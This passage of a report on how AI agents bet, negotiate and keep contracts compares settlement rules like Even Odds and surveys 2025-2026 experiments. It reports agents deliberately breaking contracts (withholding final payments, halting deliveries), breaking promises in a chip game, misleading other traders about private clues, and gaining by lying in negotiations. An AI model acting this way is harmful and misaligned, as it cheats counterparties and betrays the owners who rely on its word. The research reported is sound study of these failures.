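| 3 | 10% | 0.50 | 3 or 4 | 2 or 3 |
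| 4 | 20% | 0.75 | 3 or 4 | 4 or 5 |
| 5 | 25% | 0.20 | 5 | 4 or 5 |

In situation 3, Ruth gives the event a probability of 2/3 and Sam gives it 1/3, so an even-money bet looks good to both. Sam seems willing to bet against the event in situation 4 as well as in 3, so Ruth learns nothing from his acceptance and accepts too.

She should have taken her reasoning further. In situation 5, Ruth would know the event was unlikely and refuse. If Sam knows only that the situation is 4 or 5 and Ruth accepts, he can infer that it is 4, where the event is likely, and should refuse. So if he accepts, Ruth can infer that the situation is 3, where the bet is worth nothing to her. Sam can reach the same conclusion, and if they dislike risk at all, they won't bet.

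An agent that receives an offer should revise its credence before deciding whether to accept. Suppose A's credence is 0.8, B's is 0.4, and the price is 0.6. A expects to gain from betting only if its credence is still above 0.6 after it learns B's.

The supplier's willingness to sign its contract can be good news for the buyer, because a supplier that accepts must have a credence of at least 0.74. If the buyer trusts the supplier's judgement and raises its credence from 0.4 to 0.74, its expected gain rises from 2 to 3.7. The no-trade theorem does not apply here, because the parties have not yet made the trades that would benefit them.

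### Different models and copies of one model

Aumann's theorem applies only if agents share a prior and trust what they tell each other. Aumann cites Harsanyi's view that rational people who had always received the same information would have the same credences. On this view, two models from different developers disagree only because they learned from different data, and they should pool what they know. But developers also use different training methods, and a model cannot list everything it learned for another to check. Aumann also allowed that people who respect each other may suspect each other of systematic errors, which would give them a reason not to defer.

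Agents may not need a common prior to benefit from exchanging forecasts. *Collaborative Prediction* (2025) proves results about pooling information for learners whose only advance knowledge of the world comes from a sample of data.

Copies of one model come closer to having a common prior, though *TRACE* (2026) considers them only an approximation. If two copies report probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4, the likely reason is that they saw different private documents or that the model's answers vary randomly. In either case, their owners would do better jointly by combining the reports than by betting on the difference.

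Agreement between copies of a model is weak evidence, because copies tend to make the same mistakes. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) estimates that ten copies have the forecasting power of only about 1.4 independent forecasters. A market of ten honest copies was right 67.6 percent of the time, no better than the 70.2 percent for a single copy.

Agents must also be able to follow chains of reasoning like Ruth's. In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, Galanis (2026) gave groups of three language-model traders private clues that together revealed the answer to a yes-or-no question. If the traders had been fully rational, the price of the right answer would have approached 1. The median price was close to 1 in the two easier designs, 0.73 in a harder one, and 0.5, no better than a guess, in the hardest, which required more than two levels of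 reasoning about what others knew. More capable models, tested in April 2026, did better in all but the hardest design. The traders' public messages were usually much shorter than their private reasoning, and some traders misled the others about their clues.

Li and Deng (2025) argue in *Will AI Trade?* that identical agents might trade even with the same beliefs. In their model, each agent commits to a repeating sequence of moves, and more computing power means a longer cycle. Agents whose cycles differ slightly in length can always reach a stable outcome, while agents with identical cycles sometimes can't. Li and Deng interpret the endless adjustment that follows as a form of trade. This is a loose analogy, since the agents never agree on a price, and it gives little reason to expect copies of an AI model to bet with each other.

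### Comparing standards of fairness

If A and B bet, the standards of fairness conflict. The table shows A's average winnings under four rules, depending on the event's real probability. B's average winnings are the negative of A's.

| Rule | Price | Pot | Real probability 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even Odds | 0.600 | 80 | +16 | 0 | −16 |
| Equal gains, full stakes | 0.600 | 166.7 | +33.3 | 0 | −33.3 |
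| Nash bargaining | 0.533 | 187.5 | +50 | +12.5 | −25 |
| Pari-mutuel consensus | 0.500 | 200 | +60 | +20 | −20 |

Equal subjective gain can be justified without treating both gains as real. An outsider who thinks A and B are equally likely to be right would expect neither to profit under the first two rules, but would expect A to make 12.5 per bet under Nash bargaining and 20 under the pari-mutuel rule.

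The bargaining solutions make more sense for the supplier's contract than for a side bet, because the job can create real value that the agents have to divide. In a side bet, a bargaining solution compares the gains the two agents expect, and at most one of those gains is real.

Requiring that no agent envy another rules out almost nothing when two agents bet, since B would not want A's side even at a price as lopsided as 0.41. This requirement matters more in pools, where agents on the same side can get different terms.

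Fairness can also be judged by results. Over a long series of bets, two equally accurate agents should break even, and any profit should go to the more accurate one. Even Odds meets this standard exactly, because each payment is proportional to the difference between the two agents' Brier scores, but betting full stakes at the average credence does not. Suppose A reports 0.8 against B's 0.4 and the event happens, then A reports 0.9 against B's 0.7 and another event does not happen. Their total Brier scores are equal. Under Even Odds with a maximum of 100, A wins 32 and then loses 32. With full stakes, A wins 66.7 and then loses 100.

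### Who wins in the long run

Even when two agents expect to gain equally from each bet, the better forecaster tends to win money from the other over time. Suppose A and B bet repeatedly on similar events. A always reports a probability of 0.8 and B always reports 0.4, but 55 percent of the events happen. Both are wrong, but A is further off. Under Even Odds with a maximum of 10, each expects to gain 1.6 per bet, but A actually loses 0.4 on average. After 100 bets, A is typically down 40, with about a 13 percent chance of being ahead. After 400 bets, that chance falls to about 2 percent.

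A language model with fixed weights may keep making the same error. In Galanis's markets, more capable models earned more, and each trader earned less as the average capability of its group rose. Telling the traders what had worked in earlier markets did not make prices more accurate. Owners who can afford only a weaker model could therefore lose to owners of stronger ones, even under a rule that looks fair in each bet.

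Lower stakes slow the losses but don't stop them, so they are more useful when combined with a limit on total losses. If only 40 percent of the events happen, A loses 1.6 per bet and would reach a limit of 50 after about 30 bets, when its owner could check what had gone wrong. If 55 percent happen, A would take about 125 bets to reach the limit, so small errors can go unnoticed for a long time. If A's estimate of 0.8 is right, it would almost never reach the limit.

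Disclosure deals with the cause, because if A learns that only 55 percent of such events happen, it can correct its credence before betting again. But if B does not see the same record, B becomes the worse forecaster and loses about 0.2 per bet to A at the same maximum. If both see the record and trust it, they no longer disagree and have no reason to bet. The winning agent has little reason to share such a record voluntarily, so a platform would have to require it.

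Requiring agents to share everything they know would give them less reason to gather information. Brunnermeier and colleagues describe two traders with the same beliefs, one of whom can pay for information that would help both reduce their risks. That trader receives only half the benefit, so it sometimes declines to pay even when the information is worth more to the two of them than it costs. If the two disagree about other things, the information also helps the trader bet, which gives it an extra reason to pay. An agent that had to hand over its research before every bet would lose that extra reason. It could instead publish how often its past forecasts came true, which would help the other side judge the bet without giving the research away.

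## How AI agents handle uncertain terms in practice

The rules for bets and contracts assume that agents can work out what a deal is worth to them, accept it if it benefits them, and pay if they lose. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, language-model agents reached some agreement in most negotiations, but the weaker models often signed contracts that lost them money, and some of the strongest broke their contracts when doing so was profitable.

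### Negotiating a risky supply contract

*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on a problem much like the delivery contract described earlier. In the paper's ContractSim simulation, a customer and a caterer negotiate a contract in ordinary language and then carry it out over 11 weeks. The customer pays in six of the weeks, and in the five weeks between them the caterer buys ingredients and delivers pizza, pasta and soup.

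In the least risky version, the ingredients for a pizza cost $4 and the customer values the pizza at $12. In the riskiest version, ingredient prices vary at random, between half and all of each order arrives, and up to two units of each leftover ingredient spoil every week. The ingredients then cost about $8 on average for a pizza and about $3.30 for a soup. The customer values a soup at only $3 but needs at least one in every delivery week. Only the caterer knows the odds of these random events.

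The agents ran on Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each of the nine pairings negotiated three times in each of six versions, and 159 of the 162 negotiations ended in a contract. With little or no randomness, all nine pairings reached contracts that benefited both sides on average. With high randomness, seven of the nine did so when the customer valued the food highly, and only three did when the customer did not. Across all six versions, about 15 percent of the contracts did not benefit both sides. These agents made too many deals, whereas the usual worry in bargaining theory is that people make too few.

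Better contracts were available in the riskiest version. A simple program found contracts that benefited both sides, without either side revealing its private information. It began with high demands, lowered them over time and made random changes to the other side's last offer. The language models often passed over a good offer and later accepted a worse one.

The agents also left out contingency clauses unless told to include them, although Shahidi and colleagues had hoped that AI agents would write the tailor-made clauses that people don't have time for. A contract could say, for example, that the caterer would deliver missing dishes the following week, replace them with others of equal value, or accept a smaller payment. When the agents did include such clauses, the contracts were little easier to fulfil. Well-chosen clauses could have given both sides more at the same level of reliability,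 so the agents apparently chose theirs badly.

### Keeping to the contract

Sajja and colleagues tested how agents carry out a contract by giving them 180 ready-made ones. The other party was a program that kept its side for as long as the agent did. The agents, whose only instruction was to maximise their own payoff, broke the contract in 16 to 90 percent of games, depending on the model and its role.

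Gemini 3.6 Flash as caterer had the lowest rate of broken contracts, and GPT-5.6 Sol as customer had the highest. GPT-5.6 Sol typically withheld the final payment once all the food had arrived, and it finished with food and money worth $366 on average, compared with $344 for a program that kept its contracts. Claude Opus 5 broke 42 percent of its contracts as caterer. In one game, it stopped delivering partway through because the remaining payments no longer covered the cost of finishing the job.

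Breaches were about as common when the contract was easy to keep as when it was hard. Using AI to help read the agents' reasoning, the researchers classed 94 percent of the customers' breaches as deliberate, against 56 percent of the caterers'. When the researchers forbade breaches or told the agents that they would deal with the same party again, the breach rate fell to between 2.8 and 13.1 percent. The agents also earned less, and the caterers earned much less than the program that kept its word.

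Breaches on this scale would ruin many bets. Under Even Odds with a maximum of 100, A expects to gain 16 if B always pays when it loses. If B pays only half the time, A's expected gain falls to 3.2, and if B pays less than 37.5 percent of the time, A expects to lose money. An escrow service that holds both stakes solves this problem for a bet. It helps less with a supply contract, because the supplier owes work and the service can only hold money.

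*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tested whether automatic enforcement helps. In its board game, CT-Bench, two copies of a model cross a grid of coloured squares, and each must give up a chip of the matching colour for every move. One holds red chips and the other blue, so they often need each other's chips. Each scores 20 points for reaching the goal and 5 for every chip it has left. The six models tested were GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, two Llama models and two Qwen 3 models, all much less capable than the best models of 2026.

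In the main version of the game, players could promise to pay for each other's moves, but nothing enforced these promises. On average, players broke 32 percent of them, ranging from 1 percent for Haiku to 94 percent for the smaller Qwen model. The researchers then let the players negotiate a contract before the game began.

The most successful type of contract listed the squares each player would pay for, and a program made the payments. On boards where each player needed the other, both reached the goal in 79 percent of games, against 61 percent without a contract. When the players made the same kind of agreement in ordinary language, and a model judged at each move whether it applied, they both reached it in 46 percent. The ordinary-language contracts covered as many squares as the coded ones, but the players still needed some further trades and usually refused them, saying they already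 had a contract.

On 40 of the 80 boards, one player could reach the goal alone and score 70, while the other would score nothing without help. A deal could benefit both. If the weaker player needed help with one move and paid for two of the stronger player's moves in return, the weaker player would score 65 and the stronger 75. Without a contract, no model made both players better off on any of these boards. The coded contracts raised the weaker player's average score by 68 percent but did not significantly change the stronger player's.

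One reason is that about half of these coded contracts had each player pay for the same number of squares. The stronger player gets only 70 points from such an exchange, even though it looks fair, and it could have scored those 70 points alone. The models ignored this fallback score, which bargaining theory calls the disagreement point. In a third type of contract, the players agreed to transfer points after reaching the goal. Those deals were often very unequal, and on 39 percent of the unequal boards only one player was to receive any points.

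### Good deals that agents delay or miss

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) found that most of the language models it studied were good at reaching agreement but slow. In the study, a seller who makes goods for $30 each and a buyer who resells them for $60 negotiate a quantity and a total payment. The buyer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40, while the seller considers the two equally likely. The researchers ran 9,840 negotiations with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max. They compared the results with a Bayesian benchmark, in which fully rational agents draw the right conclusions from each other's offers.

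In the main test, where each model negotiated with a copy of itself, the agents agreed 98.9 percent of the time and achieved 95.4 percent of the possible joint gain. But they took about three rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the benchmark. When the researchers discounted the gains for each round of delay, the agents achieved 66 percent of the maximum, while rational agents achieved 96 percent. Language models can finish a round in seconds, so this loss matters only if such short delays greatly reduce the value of a deal.

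Sellers caused part of the delay by compromising too early. Those who made the first offer proposed about 60 units on average, which was halfway between the two levels of demand and wrong for both kinds of buyer. A rational seller would instead make an offer that only a high-demand buyer would accept, and learn the buyer's type from the reply.

The older models made the more serious mistake of accepting losses despite instructions not to. Among deals made by the weakest model from each company, 19.2 percent lost money for one side. The rate was 36 percent for GPT-4o-mini, 0.6 percent for the middle tier and zero for the three best models. In most of the losing deals, the buyer agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn from the goods.

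Agents can also miss good deals because they know too much. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, November 2026) reports tests of ten models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI in three kinds of market, varying how much the models knew about the other side. In the auctions, three buyers and three sellers all named their prices at the same time. In one condition they knew the ranking of everyone's values or costs, and in another they knew the exact figures.

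With exact figures, sellers asked for more and most buyers offered less, so many worthwhile trades failed. The share of possible gains achieved fell from 95 to 64 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and from 97 to 62 percent for Grok 4.7. The right pairs still met, because the submitted prices ranked the buyers and sellers almost perfectly.

When one buyer bargained with one seller, exact information led to more deals but less equal splits of the gain. With a limit of four messages, copies of GPT-5.1 failed to agree in 30 percent of cases when they knew only whether a profitable deal was possible, and in 7 percent when they knew the exact values. But the average fairness score of their agreements fell from 0.84 (equivalent to a 70–30 split) to 0.24 (about 94–6). Most models divided the gain more evenly when they could exchange six messages instead of two.

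Exact information helps more when the hard part is finding a good deal. In exchanges of two goods, it lowered GPT-6 Sol's share of the possible gains from 98 to 91 percent and raised Claude Sonnet 5's from 72 to 86 percent. With ten goods, it helped nine of the ten models and made almost no difference to GPT-6 Sol. Setting the price of a bet is more like negotiating over a single good. An escrow service could tell A and B that some price would suit them both without revealing their credences, although nobody seems to have tested this with credences.

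### Stronger and weaker bargainers

Stronger agents have got better deals in a real market. Liang and Xu report that in Anthropic's *Project Deal*, agents running on more capable Claude models sold their owners' belongings for more and bought other people's for less. Simulations using only OpenAI models gave the same result. GPT-5.2 made an average profit of $931 when it sold to the weaker GPT-5-mini, while GPT-5-mini made $680 when it sold to GPT-5.2. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) also found large differences in bargaining ability among older models in simulated consumer purchases, and the seller's model affected the result more than the buyer's.

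Capability predicts an agent's share of the gain less well when the models come from different companies. When Liang and Xu paired the three companies' best models, Gemini 3 Pro took 67 percent of the gain as a buyer, but Qwen3-Max kept only 27 percent as a seller. Instructions mattered even more. In the main test, about 90 percent of the explained variation in how the two sides divided the gain came from how patient the researchers had told each agent to be. An owner with a weaker model might do better by changing its instructions than by paying for an upgrade.

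The models also tended to divide the gain more equally than the benchmark did. When the buyer was much less patient than the seller, the buyer got 40 percent of the gain, compared with 13 percent in the benchmark. When the buyer was much more patient, the buyer got 71 percent, compared with 91 percent in the benchmark.

A strong agent's advantage over people depends on the type of deal. *PieArena* tested GPT-5 in negotiations with business students at the end of a negotiation course. GPT-5 took 60 percent of the gain when haggling over the price of a property. When negotiating a job offer with several terms, it took 46 percent, which was not significantly different from the students' share. When models negotiated with each other over several terms, agents that lied more than their opponents took slightly more of the gain. A fixed formula such as Even Odds would remove any advantage from haggling,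 but the better forecaster would still tend to win.

### Calibration and betting

An agent is well calibrated if the events it gives a probability of 80 percent happen about 80 percent of the time. Many models have been overconfident. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Nel that found frontier models were overconfident on 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi. Most of the models did worse than a forecaster who always gave the average frequency of such events. Expert forecasters beat the leading models of 2025 on ForecastBench, a regularly updated test.

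Those results are too old to describe the best models of late 2026. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) compared four frontier models with a bookmaker over 104 matches played that summer, whose results could not have been in the models' training data. The models made similar predictions and could not beat the betting market, but they differed sharply in calibration and betting discipline. An owner would therefore need to check a model's own record before trusting its stated probabilities, even under a truthful rule, because such a rule rewards honesty but does not correct overconfidence.

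Some agents lose money because they trade too much. *PredictionMarketBench* (2026) tests agents on replays of past trading in real prediction markets. GPT-4.1 nano, a small, older model, lost more than a program that traded at random, mainly because the random program traded far less. Other agents hardly trade. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) describes a market of ten GPT-5.2 agents with private information about the outcome. In pilot runs, agents told to be cautious put most or all of their money elsewhere, and the researchers left them out of the final experiment. Whether a bet happens can therefore depend on an owner's instructions about risk.

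Markets of language models also have trouble finding the right price. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) reports that in auctions where buyers and sellers both name prices, language models settled on the competitive price less reliably than human traders did. In the market of ten similar agents in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, each agent staked a share of its wealth equal to the gap between its confidence and the price. This is more cautious than Kelly betting. At a price of 0.6, an agent with a confidence of 0.8 would stake 20 percent of its wealth instead of 50 percent. Accurate agents could grow richer over 50 questions and gain influence on the price, but this helped little because the agents tended to be wrong on the same questions.

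Better models seem to avoid the worst errors. In Galanis's markets, more capable groups did not significantly improve the typical price, but fewer of their markets ended with the wrong answer priced as almost certain. On the hardest puzzle, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often left the price near 0.5, whereas earlier models had been confidently wrong.

The earlier models also showed little sign of planning ahead. They revealed more of their private clues in rounds three, six and nine, as if the market were about to close, even when more rounds remained. Telling them to think about future rounds made no difference. Agents like these would probably struggle to carry out the bluff described earlier, in which a trader accepts a loss on one trade to profit from the next.

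### Disagreement about the same event

In most of the negotiation experiments, the agents differ in their private costs or values, or one agent knows something the other does not. These experiments do not involve two agents with different credences about the same event.

| Experiment | What differs between the agents | Do beliefs about a shared event differ? |
|---|---|---|
| Sajja and colleagues | Values and costs; only the caterer knows the odds | Not by design |
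| Wyse and colleagues | Chips and possible routes | No |
| Liang and Xu | The buyer knows the level of demand | Only because the seller lacks this information |
| Erdogan and colleagues | Values and costs | No |
| *PieArena*, licensing case | Beliefs about regulatory approval | Yes, by a fixed amount |
| Galanis | Private clues to one answer | Yes, until the traders pool their clues |

The licensing case in *PieArena* comes closest to the problem of A and B. An inventor and a firm negotiate an upfront payment and a bonus that the firm pays only if regulators approve the invention. The inventor is much more optimistic about approval than the firm, which has some control over the outcome because it is the one seeking approval. If the inventor's credence in approval were 0.8 and the firm's were 0.4, each 10 units of bonus would have an expected value of 8 to the inventor and an expected cost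 of 4 to the firm. Both could therefore expect to gain from a smaller upfront payment and a larger bonus.

The researchers tested 13 models on this case. GPT-5 ranked first across all the negotiations between models but eighth on this one, although many of the models' estimates overlap. Skill at haggling over a price may not carry over to contracts that depend on beliefs. The published rates of agreement combine this case with a job negotiation and range from 80 to 98 percent, so some pairs failed to close deals that would have benefited both. Because the gap between the two beliefs never changes, the results cannot show how the terms change with the size of the disagreement.

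No experiment appears to have directly compared the settlement rules between AI agents, and the tests of WALLA kept the models' forecasts fixed. Existing work therefore doesn't show whether a language model with a credence of 0.8 would discover that it can expect to earn more by reporting just over 0.4 when the price is an average, or whether it would report honestly under Even Odds. Researchers could find out by giving two agents evidence that supports credences of 0.8 and 0.4 and having them settle the same bet under each rule. They could then repeat the test with closer credences, where Even Odds makes the stakes very small and agents have the most reason to bypass it.
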